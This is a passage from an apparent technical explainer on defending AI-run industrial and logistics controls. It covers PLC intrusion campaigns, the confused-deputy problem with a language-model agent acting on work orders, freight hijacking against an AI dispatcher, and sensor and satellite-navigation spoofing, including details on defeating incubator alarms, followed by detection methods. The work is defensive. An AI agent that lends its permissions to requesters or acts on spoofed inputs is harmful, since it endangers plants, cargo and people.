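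The intruders looked for PLCs they could reach directly from the internet. They connected from rented servers with the manufacturers' own programming software: Studio 5000 Logix Designer for Rockwell Automation's controllers, EcoStruxure Control Expert for Schneider Electric's and TIA Portal for Siemens's. The PLCs responded as they would to any engineer. In one case the intruders also installed remote-access software on victims' modems. The advisory reports no new flaw in the products and describes the targeted devices as misconfigured.

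The intruders first copied the project file, which contains the PLC's program and settings. Then they changed or deleted parts of the logic, including code modules reused throughout the program. They altered the values on operator displays and in supervisory systems. They also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without anyone being alerted. At one site, the FBI found that a new project file kept the logic that downstream equipment needed but added instructions that overrode the ones keeping the process within safe limits. A plant altered this way keeps running, so the change is hard to notice.

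On the water tank, the equivalent would be a program that runs the pump but never stops it, deletes the high-level alarm and sends the display a steady 3.0 m. Staff would see a normal level for the roughly two hours the tank takes to overflow. An AI controller that gets its levels from the same PLC would receive the same 3.0 m reading and have no reason to intervene.

Despite this access, the activity caused operational disruption and financial loss in only a few cases, according to the advisory, which mentions no injuries.

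Later research explains why the connections were hard to spot. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, thinks the CyberAv3ngers group probably connected with standard engineering software, so its traffic could pass for authorised work. Unit 42's report with Siemens, *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), traces the group's move from defacing operator screens to manipulating safety controls. According to IntelFusions' summary of the findings, *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the group spent 18 months assembling more than 65 rented hosts. Between March and June 2026, one workstation in Switzerland gained the tools for another type of industrial equipment roughly every month.

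The agencies "assess" that a group affiliated with Iran is responsible for the campaign, so attribution should be no firmer than that. They mention CyberAv3ngers, a group tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, as the source of similar earlier activity. Unit 42, not the agencies, identified CyberAv3ngers as the group behind the 2026 campaign. The Swiss workstation's address appears in both Unit 42's account and the advisory's list, so the two probably describe the same operation, but the shared address is not further evidence of who carried it out.

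The earlier activity was cruder. From November 2023, CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 Unitronics controllers. These were reachable from the internet and still had their default passwords, according to CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023).

The campaign is a test case for both authentication and permission. A PLC that required a certificate would have rejected a rented server in Switzerland, and so would a firewall that admitted only the plant's own computers. Permission matters when an attacker comes in through a contractor's real laptop. The mode switch protects against both kinds of attack. In the advisory, the agencies tell operators to put it in the run position, but to inspect the project file first, because the switch also locks in whatever program is already there, including a malicious one. For Siemens controllers with a software lock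 instead of a key, they recommend programming protection, which is weaker because a thief can copy a password.

ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) adds an alert whenever somebody loads a program, changes a set point or edits an alarm without a matching work order. To avoid the alert, a forger would need a false work order as well as access to the PLC. This is a good rule for a plant with orderly paperwork, but at a small utility where one person does everything from memory, that person's own work would trigger most of the alerts.

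### The July disruptions

On 26 and 27 July 2026, days after the agencies updated their advisory, an attack hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to the state statement in Water Technology's *Minnesota Water Systems Hit by Coordinated Cyberattack*. The methods that investigators have described differ enough to treat this attack as separate from the earlier campaign, although news reports often link the two.

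The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), issued on 30 July with the Environmental Protection Agency, describes intrusions at utilities in at least seven states. The intruders changed the network addresses of two older Rockwell models, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, and set passwords on them. Staff could no longer monitor their equipment and sometimes could not control it. At least one organisation also found altered programs at several of its sites. AA26-097A does not list either MicroLogix model by name.

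These controllers could require passwords, but their owners had left that feature off, and whoever turns it on first decides who is locked out. A CISA bulletin (2026) reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Utilities also can't write rules for connections they don't know about, and the bulletin warned that some of the exposed connections ran through undocumented cellular modems installed by suppliers.

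In Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,700 people, an operator found the treatment plant's pump stopped on a Monday morning. According to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, residents were asked to save water while the city drew on a storage tank, and workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump manually.

CISA later counted more than 100 exposed water systems, in at least 12 states, that attackers had targeted in July. It said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). SecureWorld concludes that most were attempts at reconnaissance and access. That may be right, but at least some went further, since the FBI alert mentions lost pressure and flooding.

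Attribution is weaker here than for the spring campaign. The FBI named no country in its alert. At the end of July, The Hacker News (2026) noted that Minnesota officials had not published the type of controller or how the attackers got in. US intelligence officials thought Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attack, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 2 August that the agencies had reached no definitive conclusion. Later that month, the think tank commentary *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from CSIS, still described Iranian responsibility as likely but unconfirmed by the government.

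CyberAv3ngers claimed the attacks, but that claim deserves little weight because the group had falsely claimed to have compromised several infrastructure organisations in Israel, according to CISA's 2023 advisory. The pattern of targets is better evidence of Iranian involvement, but almost anyone could target exposed controllers with weak passwords.

### Oldsmar: an order without a known sender

In an older case, investigators could not establish that there was an intruder. On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, a city of about 15,000 people, reported seeing the cursor move by itself. The set point for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that plants use in small amounts to control acidity, rose from 100 parts per million to 11,100. The operator immediately changed it back. Three days later the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, announced that somebody had broken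 in through remote-access software. Officials added that the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other checks would have caught the change. For two years Oldsmar was the standard example of an attack on drinking water.

In 2023 Al Braithwaite, who was city manager when the Oldsmar incident happened, called it a "non-event" and said the investigation had pointed to an employee's mistake. The FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion, which is weaker than finding that no intrusion took place. The public evidence does not settle the matter, so Oldsmar shouldn't appear in lists of proven attacks, although many still include it.

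Such a case may be hard to settle partly because the plant's computers reportedly shared a single password for remote access. A log from such a system can show that somebody used the password, but not whether it was the operator on duty, a colleague at home or a stranger.

No operator needs 111 times the normal dose. If the PLC had been set to reject anything above, say, 200 parts per million, it would have blocked the order without anyone having to determine whether it came from an intruder or from an employee's mistake.

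### The confused deputy

Limits on senders can fail when a program acts on behalf of someone else, because they assume that the sender of an order is the one who wants it carried out. Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), with a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler could write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it let users name a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the computer allowed the write and the billing data was lost.

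The compiler got its access rights from one party and its instructions from another, and the computer checked only the rights. Nobody had stolen a password or broken the access rules.

An AI controller with one broad credential is in the compiler's position. Suppose a language-model agent runs a district's water tanks and can operate every pump and valve. It reads work orders, which any technician may file. A technician, or someone using a technician's account, files a tank-cleaning order that asks for valve 7 to be opened at ten. The technician isn't authorized to open valve 7, but the agent is, so it sends the command with its own valid tag and the PLC opens the valve.

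Prompt injection is one way to exploit a deputy, but a polite, plausible request also works, and a better model may be more likely to carry it out. The more people and documents an agent takes input from, the more people can use its permissions to order actions they couldn't order themselves.

The remedy is to check the rights of the person who asked as well as those of the agent. If R(agent) is the set of actions the agent may take and R(requester) the set the requester may take, the PLC or gateway should accept an action only if it lies in both:

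allowed = R(agent) ∩ R(requester)

The technician's set contains no valve commands, so the intersection contains none either and the drain stays shut. This requires ordinary software to attach the requester's verified identity to the job before the model sees it, and to compare the rights after the model has answered. The model can't be trusted to report who asked, for the same reason that it can't be trusted to verify a signature.

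Permissions are harder to set when several people contribute to one decision. If the merged text in Xia's design contains an operator's order and a technician's note, it is unclear whose rights the agent should act under. A strict rule allows only the actions that every contributor may order. Since the technician may only view settings, a single note would stop the agent from changing anything. A lenient rule counts only the rights of the operator who started the job. The agent can then work, but the technician's note may influence how it uses the operator's rights.

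A workable compromise is to require different authority for different actions. For a set point within the normal range, the operator's rights are enough, because the range limits the harm. For the drain, the gateway could require a credential that names valve 7 and comes directly from somebody entitled to open it. The agent can pass this credential to the PLC but cannot create one. This is close to Hardy's solution, in which the right to use a file is passed along with the request instead of belonging permanently to the program.

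### Why an AI controller needs its own identity

An AI agent often starts out using a person's login, because the software it has to operate was built for people. If it shares an operator's account, the PLC can't apply a narrower range to the agent than to the operator, and staff can't revoke the agent's access without also revoking the operator's. After an incident, staff would have the same difficulty as at Oldsmar in working out who was responsible, with the agent as an additional possibility.

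A separate identity solves these problems at little cost, but the log should record more than the agent's name. After the valve 7 incident, an entry recording only that the agent opened the valve would be correct but of little use. Investigators would want to know who made the request, the work order, the model version, the readings the agent received and the rule that allowed the command. The PLC or gateway should write the entry, since an agent that has been misled may also describe its own actions wrongly.

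Separate identities help with other software too. An advisory from the NSA and four other US agencies warns of attackers who prepare to exploit Siemens controllers with AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. Monitoring requires only read access. If a site gives each tool its own identity and limits monitoring tools to that access, a script that takes over a monitoring tool's identity can still collect information, but the PLC will reject its attempts to write.

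### Freight: the right truck for the load

In logistics, the dangerous order is often "release the load", and thieves have become good at passing as people entitled to collect it. Verisk CargoNet, which collects theft reports from the industry, put cargo losses in the United States and Canada at about $725 million in 2025. That was about 60% more than in 2024, although the number of incidents stayed near 3,600, so thieves were evidently choosing more valuable loads. The total covers all kinds of cargo theft and doesn't separate out theft by deception.

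Deception takes two main forms. An impersonator uses the name and registration number of a real haulage company but a different phone number and email address. A hijacker takes over the real company's account. The security firm Proofpoint described the second method in November 2025. Criminals post a false job on a load board, an online marketplace for freight, and send hauliers who respond a link that installs remote-access software. They then bid for real loads under the victim's name. In one reported case they deleted the company's bookings, blocked its dispatcher's notifications and added their own device to the dispatcher's phone extension.

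For example, an AI dispatcher has to move $250,000 worth of copper cable on Friday. It can choose a haulier, send the collection number and tell the warehouse to hand over the goods. A message arrives from a haulier the shipper has used for years, accepting the job and naming a driver.

Authentication stops the impersonator, whose message doesn't come from the haulier's registered account, but not the hijacker, whose message does. Restricting permissions by role doesn't stop the hijacker either, because the real haulier is allowed to collect copper and whoever controls its account gets the same permission. A value limit would help if the AI could release only loads under, say, $50,000 by itself and had to refer the copper to a person. But a person who checks by reading the same emails will approve the theft, and one who telephones the dispatcher may reach the thief.

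Many companies also freeze an account for a few days after its contact or bank details change. This stops careless hijackers, but not those who send a truck without changing the details.

The thief has to send a truck, so the permission should attach to the truck. The warehouse would release goods only to a driver and vehicle that the haulier registered before the shipper offered the load. To add a driver later, someone at the shipper would have to confirm the change with a second contact at the haulier, whose number the shipper recorded when the two companies signed the contract. The hijacker could still accept the job in the haulier's name, but the driver who arrives on Friday would not be on the list, and neither would a driver sent by the impersonator.

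The rule would not stop a registered driver who steals the load, or a thief with convincing copies of the driver's licence and number plates. It also causes delays when a haulier has to replace a sick driver at short notice. But if each call costs $5 of staff time, the check pays for itself if it prevents one theft of a $250,000 load in every 50,000 calls.

The AI dispatcher can still do most of its work under this rule, including choosing the haulier and planning the route, but it must not be able to edit the list of drivers. If it can, the hijacker only has to write that the usual driver is ill and ask the dispatcher to add another.

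## Authentic readings that are false: deceived sensors and satellite navigation

After a registered driver collects the copper, the shipper usually tracks the truck by the position it sends. That message can have a valid certificate and arrive unaltered but still give the wrong location. Level sensors and thermostats can also send authenticated readings that are false, so the assumption that the digitised value matches the physical one needs separate evidence.

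### From the water's surface to the signed message

Suppose the water in the tank stands at 2.0 m, which puts its surface 3.0 m below the level sensor. A transducer, a part that converts one physical quantity into another, sends out a pulse of sound. The echo returns after 2 × 3.0 / 343 = 0.0175 seconds, and the transducer turns it into a very small voltage. An amplifier enlarges the voltage, a filter removes noise, and an analogue-to-digital converter turns the result into numbers. The sensor calculates the level from the delay and puts 10.4 milliamperes on the wire to the PLC, which converts the current back into a level h = 2.0 m. The PLC then adds a counter c, computes a tag and sends all three to the AI controller:

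t = MAC(K, h, c)

The tag covers h and c, but not the steps that produced h. When an attacker's board under the roof makes the sensor report 4.5 m, as in the earlier example, the PLC computes a valid tag for that reading.

A sensor that signs its own readings also protects them on the wire to the PLC, but it can't sign anything before the analog-to-digital converter, where the signal is only a voltage.

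### Faults, false surroundings and injected signals

A wall thermostat reads 26 °C in a classroom that is at 17 °C, so the AI controller turns the heating off. The thermostat may be faulty, perhaps because a component has aged. Somebody may have put a lamp under it, so that it correctly measures its own temperature, which is higher than the room's. Or an attacker may be using radio waves, sound or light to inject a false signal into the electronics while the thermostat itself is at 17 °C.

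A technician could hold a reference thermometer against the thermostat. It would show 17 °C if the thermostat were faulty and 26 °C if the thermostat were being heated. Injection is harder to diagnose because the effect stops when the attacker switches off the transmitter, and it may affect the reference thermometer too. *Trick or Heat?* (Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) reports raising the reading of one such laboratory thermometer from 26 to 49 °C with a 4-watt transmitter half a metre away.

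The cause also determines whether a second sensor helps. Faults usually affect one sensor at a time, and a lamp affects only what it heats, but a transmitter can shift the readings of every similar sensor nearby.

### Sound and light

An accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs. When the device accelerates, the mass moves a distance d from its resting place, and the chip works out the acceleration as a = −kd/m, where k is the stiffness of the springs and m the mass. Sound moves the mass too, most strongly at its resonant frequency. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, in *WALNUT*, model the measured signal ŝ as the true acceleration s plus a wave of strength A, frequency F and phase φ:

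ŝ(t) = s(t) + A cos(2πFt + φ)

To test the model, they shook an accelerometer at 70 Hz while a speaker 10 cm above it played a tone at the accelerometer's resonant frequency, 2,900 Hz. The output was the sum of the two, as predicted.

A good filter would remove such a fast tone before it reached the converter. If the filter is too weak, the tone gets through, and the converter samples it too slowly to record its true frequency. For example, a chip that takes 1,000 samples a second samples a 3,001 Hz tone at almost the same point in its wave each time, so the readings rise and fall once a second, as if the device were swaying. A weak amplifier cuts off the peaks of a loud signal, and if it cuts more from one side than the other, a stationary chip appears to accelerate steadily.

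Trippel and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers and found 15 vulnerable through the filter and 13 through the amplifier. With a $5 speaker, they added 3,000 false steps an hour to a Fitbit. They also steered a toy car by playing a music file on the smartphone that controlled it. This worked because the driving app relied on the phone's accelerometer.

Later work found complete devices harder to control than bare chips. *Injected and Delivered* (2018) points out that the filter attacks in *WALNUT* used exposed sensors wired to a circuit board, where the attacker could watch the readings. In its own tests of 25 devices with built-in sensors, sound affected 23, though the degree of control varied. According to the survey *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), researchers controlled gyroscopes, which measure rotation,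 in phones, scooters and screwdrivers, but could only disrupt accelerometers in the same tests. Control often lasted just one or two seconds, and 30 at most, because small drifts in a chip's sampling rate spoil the pattern. Such brief control could unbalance a scooter but would hardly matter to a controller that adjusts a valve every five minutes.

Light can also inject signals. *Light Commands* (2020) describes using lasers to inject audio into voice-controlled devices. If a machine takes spoken orders, a false sound reading is also a false command. Tu and colleagues cite an experiment in which light made medical infusion pumps deliver too much or too little fluid.

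### Radio waves and temperature

With radio waves, an attacker can hold a false temperature steady for as long as the transmitter runs. The wire between a sensor and its amplifier acts as an aerial. The amplifier is not meant to respond to signals at hundreds of megahertz, but its transistors respond slightly more to one half of each wave than to the other, which leaves a small constant voltage. Engineers call this rectification. The later stages of the circuit have no way to distinguish that voltage from one caused by heat. For a common type of transistor, the current changes by

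ΔI = (V / V_T)² × I_C / 4

where V is the amplitude of the injected signal, I_C the transistor's normal current and V_T a constant of about 25.7 millivolts. The attacker can therefore choose the size of the error by adjusting the transmitter's power. Some frequencies raise the reading and others lower it.

Tu and colleagues tried this on an infant incubator, the Air-Shields Isolette C100, with 4 watts of power. From 1 m away, they raised its skin temperature reading by 8.5 °C at 515 MHz and lowered it by 4.3 °C at 910 MHz. The incubator corrected for these errors as it would for a real change. From 1.9 m, they made it heat the cabin to 38.5 °C in less than ten minutes. From 1 m, they made it cool from 36 to 29 °C. The attack also worked from the next room, through a wall 15 cm thick.

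None of the incubator's alarms went off. One sounds if the skin reading differs from the set temperature by more than 1 °C, but an attacker who raises the signal's power slowly can keep the difference below that while the heater compensates. Another sounds when the air exceeds 38.5 °C, so the attacker can stop heating at that point. The incubator has no alarm for a cold cabin. The attack is limited in practice because the attacker must at first see the display or the heating lights to find the right frequency and power.

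The range varied greatly between products. From 2 m, the transmitter added 32.9 °C to the reading of an Inkbird ITC-100RH, a consumer temperature controller. The effect is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so a 0.5 °C error should still be possible at 2 × √(32.9 / 0.5), or about 16 m. For a well-shielded metal test chamber, the antenna had to be within 0.3 m to cause the same error.

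### Jamming, spoofing and rebroadcasting satellite signals

For much of logistics, the most important sensor is a satellite navigation receiver. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time. The receiver multiplies a signal's travel time by the speed of light c to get a distance, so an error of a millionth of a second amounts to 300 m. Its own clock is also slightly wrong, by an unknown amount b. If the receiver is at x and satellite i at sᵢ, the distance it measures is

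ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb

With four satellites, the receiver can solve for its three coordinates and b.

Jamming drowns out satellite signals with noise. The receiver loses its position, and the loss is usually obvious. Spoofing replaces the signals with stronger counterfeits, so the receiver keeps working but gives false coordinates. Like a thermostat with a lamp under it, the receiver correctly measures a misleading input. Civilian GPS signals are usually neither encrypted nor authenticated, which makes them easier to counterfeit.

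In rebroadcasting, an attacker picks up genuine signals with an antenna at some other place a and transmits them again after a delay d. The victim's receiver then measures

ρᵢ = |a − sᵢ| + c(b + d)

This equation has the same form as the previous one. The receiver therefore reports *a* as its position and treats the delay as a clock error, even though every bit of data in the signal came from a satellite.

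Suppose the trailer with the copper has a lock that opens only at the customer's yard. Jamming the satellite signals would leave the lock shut. But a thief who spoofs the yard's coordinates, or relays satellite signals from an antenna beside the yard's gate, could open it in a lay-by, and an AI dispatcher would receive an authenticated message that the load had arrived.

### The MSC Antonia and the number of ships affected

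On 10 May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off Jeddah in Saudi Arabia. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) reports that it was stuck for more than five weeks, at a cost of millions of dollars. Large ships broadcast their identity and satellite position over a radio system called AIS. *Spoofing grounding* (Maritime Risk International, 2025) reports that the *Antonia*'s AIS track jumped about before the grounding and at one point showed the ship some 80 km inland.

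Two maritime data firms soon blamed GPS interference for the grounding of the MSC Antonia. Windward thought spoofing was the likely cause, according to *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025). Pole Star Global was more certain that interference was the cause. Its analyst calls it "jamming" in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025), but describes fake signals that gave the crew a wrong position, which is spoofing.

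Raymaker and colleagues later found the same interference in older data. In January 2025, the reported positions of ships near Port Sudan had jumped onto straight false tracks. The latitude of these tracks matched that of the *Antonia*'s to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about one metre. On 21 January this happened to the bulk carrier *Charmous* and at least 11 other vessels within 50 km. The match is so close that the false signals probably came from the same transmitter, or from one with the same settings.

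The tracking data are strong evidence that the *Antonia*'s broadcast position was false and that something outside the ship caused the error. They cannot show which instruments the officers were using, or whether radar or a depth sounder could have warned them in time. MSC has not publicly confirmed spoofing, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*, so the claim that the false position led to the grounding still depends on the work of outside analysts.

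The newest figure for affected ships comes from the Strait of Hormuz, where jamming was targeting the navigation systems of up to 1,000 ships a day, according to Harding (2026) in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, published on 17 November. Reports often use "jamming" for spoofing too, so this figure does not separate ships that received false positions from ships that received no position.

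The study by Raymaker and colleagues is more precise but covers an earlier period, from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They searched AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels for movement that no ship could make, such as speeds above 60 knots or sudden departures of more than 5 km from the predicted course. They found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, with a median length of 40 minutes. The episodes clustered in 31 areas, 22 of which showed strong evidence of spoofing. Outside reports corroborated the spoofing in 13 of those 22 areas.

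The totals depend heavily on the threshold. In the Gulf of Mexico, for example, the strict criteria flagged 13 vessels and the loose ones 1,196. The researchers regard their measurements as a lower bound on spoofing worldwide, because the method misses brief episodes, attacks on a single ship and displacements below 5 km. A crew will probably reject a position 80 km inland, but near a shoal, a position that is 300 m off could look normal and put the ship aground.

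### How Galileo signs its navigation data

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, now lets receivers using its free civilian service check that navigation data, such as the satellites' orbits and clock corrections, came from Galileo unaltered. This feature, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), became operational on 24 July 2025, according to EUSPA's *From Testing to Operations*.

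With an ordinary shared key, anyone who extracted the key from one receiver could forge messages to all the others, and digital signatures take up too much space. According to the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025), a satellite has room for 600 bits of authentication data every 30 seconds, and a single 64-byte signature would use 512 of them.

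OSNMA therefore uses short tags and releases each key late, a method called TESLA. The operator prepares a chain of keys with a one-way function H, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

Kᵢ₋₁ = H(Kᵢ)

The operator starts from the last key and works back to a root key, K₀, which it signs. The satellites use the keys in the opposite order. A satellite broadcasts navigation data m with a tag MAC(Kᵢ, m) while Kᵢ is still secret, and the receiver stores both. Later the satellite broadcasts Kᵢ, and the receiver applies H repeatedly to check that Kᵢ leads back to K₀. If it does, and the tag matches, the data are genuine.

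Once Kᵢ is public, anyone can make valid tags with it, so a receiver has to reject data whose tag arrives after the key is released. This requires roughly correct time from another source. OSNMA is designed to provide newly authenticated data every 30 seconds to receivers with normal synchronisation and every 240 seconds to those with poorer clocks.

A spoofer who invents navigation data will fail this check, but someone who rebroadcasts real signals can pass it. The tags cover the data the satellite transmitted but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance. If a thief relays Galileo signals from the customer's yard, the data, tags and keys are all genuine. As long as the delay is within the clock's tolerance, the trailer's receiver authenticates the data and calculates the wrong position.

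The Union's document states this limit, listing data as authenticated and ranging (the measurement of distance) as unauthenticated. It also says that OSNMA does not guarantee the position a receiver calculates, and it allows safety-critical uses only if certified systems complement the service.

It is uncertain whether OSNMA would have protected the *Antonia*. OSNMA does not cover GPS, so the ship's receiver would have had to prefer authenticated Galileo data when the two systems disagreed. AIS data also cannot show how the attacker produced the false signals.

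A second service, Galileo's Signal Authentication Service, is meant to authenticate the distance measurement as well. It uses an encrypted signal that a forger cannot generate in advance, and receivers check the signal using data from the internet and later OSNMA keys. Internal testing with the encrypted signal began on 3 December 2025, according to EUSPA's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. An attacker could still relay the encrypted signal as it arrives, so a receiver would also need a clock accurate enough to detect the delay.

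### Defences at the sensor and what they cost

Shielding puts metal around the circuit and its wires. The metal may be cheap, but Tu and colleagues point out that displays, connectors and ventilation need openings, which let radio waves in, and that a closed case requires careful thermal design. A badly grounded shield can also create a new path for interference. Sound-absorbing material makes the sensor larger, a serious drawback for a chip a few millimetres across.

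A filter in front of the amplifier can cost very little, but it also removes fast genuine changes. This hardly matters for the tank, because the level moves only 1.5 cm a minute. A robot that needs to detect a collision can't tolerate the delay the filter adds. Averaging the readings afterwards does not help against rectification, because the false signal has by then become a steady voltage like the real one.

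Trippel and colleagues also propose a software defence. The chip takes two samples half a cycle of the resonant tone apart and averages them. At 2,900 Hz the gap is 0.00017 seconds. The true acceleration hardly changes in that time, but the tone reverses, so averaging cancels it out. This needs twice as many samples but no new hardware. It works against attacks through a weak filter, but not against the steady error from an overloaded amplifier.

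Tamper detection is meant to catch attacks that get through. A switch on the tank's hatch or a camera under the roof could reveal the board, though the switch would also set off an alarm whenever staff opened the hatch for maintenance. For radio attacks, Tu and colleagues built a detector from a software-defined radio that picked up a 503 MHz attack signal with the transmitter 3 m away. Such a detector adds parts to every protected device and must cover the frequencies that device is vulnerable to. It may also react to harmless transmitters, so someone has to decide what the equipment should do after an alarm.

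A second sensor helps most if it works on a different principle. In the test chamber, Tu and colleagues shifted the readings of two thermocouples in similar ways at the same time, although one sat behind an internal metal panel. On the tank, a pressure gauge at the bottom would measure about 20 kilopascals for 2.0 m of water, and the board under the roof wouldn't change that reading. With two kinds of instrument, the site has to buy, calibrate and maintain both. It also needs a plausibility check to detect when their readings disagree too much, and perhaps a third sensor to show which is wrong.

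A vehicle's accelerometers and gyroscopes provide an independent estimate of its movement. If a truck's satellite position jumps 5 km in a second while its accelerometer measures nothing unusual, the position is false. But inertial estimates drift, because a constant acceleration error e grows into a position error of ½et² after t seconds. An error of a thousandth of gravity, about 0.01 m/s², puts the position off by 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. Operators can pay for better sensors or limit the check to short periods, but a spoofer who moves the position slowly enough can stay within the drift. Cheap inertial chips may also be vulnerable to the sound attacks described in *WALNUT*.

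Direction-finding antennas detect a single spoofer or rebroadcaster because all its signals arrive from one direction, whereas genuine signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky. This works even when the rebroadcast data pass OSNMA. To imitate the real pattern, an attacker would need several transmitters in different places. The defender pays for several antennas, the electronics to compare their signals, and calibration. Designers commonly place the antennas about half a wavelength apart, which is about 9.5 cm at GPS's main frequency. That fits on a ship or the roof of a truck, but not in a matchbox-sized tracker on a pallet. A shipper who relies on such a tracker can still use its position to estimate arrival times, but should require something else, such as a code from the customer's staff, before the lock opens.

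## Plausibility checks: testing readings against physics and against each other

A plausibility check tests whether a reading fits physical limits, other sensors and the recent past. For example, a truck can't move 5 km in a second, so software can reject such a jump in position without knowing how an attacker produced it. Unlike tags and permissions, plausibility checks give evidence about whether a reading is true. However, a failed check is weaker evidence than a wrong tag, which shows that something is wrong with the message. An odd reading may come from an attack, a fault or a plant doing something unusual.

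### Six checks on one tank

Another example is a smaller tank, 2 m deep with a floor area of 2 square metres, whose sensor reports the level once a minute. The inlet can deliver at most 0.006 cubic metres a second, so the level can rise by at most 0.006 × 60 / 2 = 0.18 m a minute.

A range check rejects any level below 0 or above 2 m. It catches many ordinary faults without needing past readings or a second sensor. A broken wire, for instance, carries no current, which the formula for the five-metre tank converts to a level of −1.25 m. But an attacker can pass the check by choosing a value inside the range.

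A rate-of-change check compares each reading with the previous one. On the small tank, a rise from 1.0 to 1.6 m in one minute fails. The false reading from the board under the roof of the larger tank would fail too, because the level appears to jump from 2.0 to 4.5 m. The software has to keep a record of the failure, since the next reading is also 4.5 m and a change of zero passes the check.

A frozen-value check flags readings that stay the same for too long. Ripples and electrical noise normally move a level reading by a few millimetres, so ten identical values in a row are suspicious. The check suits only signals that should vary. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues recorded network traffic at a large American water facility and classified 91.5% of its signals as constant. A frozen-value check on every signal there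 would have raised alarms for almost all of them.

Agreement between sensors is harder to fake. If an echo sensor and a pressure gauge differ by more than, say, 0.05 m, one of them is wrong. With a third gauge, the software can use the middle value, which always lies between the two genuine readings if only one gauge is false. Sensors that measure different things can also be checked against each other. Urbina and colleagues found 4,310 significantly correlated pairs of signals in their recordings, without needing drawings of the plant. Models that used a correlated pair left an attacker less room to falsify readings undetected than models of single signals did, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two signals.

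Conservation of mass gives an exact relation between different instruments. Water that flows in must either flow out or raise the level:

h(k+1) = h(k) + (Q_in − Q_out) × Δt / A

Here h is the level, Q_in and Q_out are the flows, Δt is the time between readings and A is the floor area. An attacker who falsifies the level must also falsify a flow meter. The relation can also extend across a plant. Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues link two stages of a water treatment system, so measurements downstream can reveal an attack further up. Energy balances work the same way for heating.

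The last check compares each reading with a model's prediction. The mass balance is already a simple model, but many processes have no equation that short. Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues point out in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* that deriving an accurate model from physics is too difficult or expensive for most plants, and that control vendors supply tools that fit one to recorded data. The model also needs to include time delays. In a test plant where a pump adds acid to water, Urbina and colleagues found that the pH began to fall 35 time steps after the pump started, and to rise 20 steps after it stopped. A model without those delays would make correct readings look wrong whenever the pump switched on or off.

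### Residuals and cumulative sums

The residual r is the difference between a reading and the value a model predicted for it. It's never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect, so the software needs a limit on how large a residual it will accept.

A chi-square test measures the residual against its normal variation. For one sensor whose residual has standard deviation σ, it computes

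z = r² / σ²

and raises an alarm if z exceeds a threshold. For several sensors the formula becomes z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r, where Σ is a matrix that records how much each residual normally varies and how the residuals vary together. This helps when sensors usually err in the same direction. If a passing wave normally lifts both of a tank's gauges, residuals of +0.02 and −0.02 m are more suspicious than two of +0.02 m.

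*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) shows how to choose the threshold. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), z follows a chi-square distribution, so an engineer can look up the threshold for any false alarm rate. For one sensor and a rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 10.8, which corresponds to a residual of about 3.3 standard deviations.

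The chi-square test considers each moment separately. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, also remembers earlier residuals:

S = max(0, S + |r| − b)

The software starts with S = 0, updates it at every reading and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. The allowance b has to be larger than the average size of a normal residual, or S will climb even when nothing is wrong.

Suppose the small tank's outlet is shut and the inlet delivers 0.004 cubic metres a second. The level rises by 0.004 × 60 / 2 = 0.12 m a minute. When it reaches 1.00 m, the sensor freezes. Each minute the software adds 0.12 m to the last reading and predicts 1.12 m, but receives 1.00 m. With b = 0.02 m and a threshold of 0.30 m, the sum changes as follows.

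| Minute | True level | Reading | Size of residual | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 m | 1.00 m | 0.12 m | 0.10 m |
| 2 | 1.24 m | 1.00 m | 0.12 m | 0.20 m |
| 3 | 1.36 m | 1.00 m | 0.12 m | 0.30 m |
| 4 | 1.48 m | 1.00 m | 0.12 m | 0.40 m, alarm |

In minute 3 the sum equals the threshold but doesn't exceed it. The alarm comes in minute 4, at a true level of 1.48 m, which leaves a little over four minutes to close the inlet before the tank overflows. The range and rate-of-change checks never trigger, because the reading stays at 1.00 m, which is a normal level.

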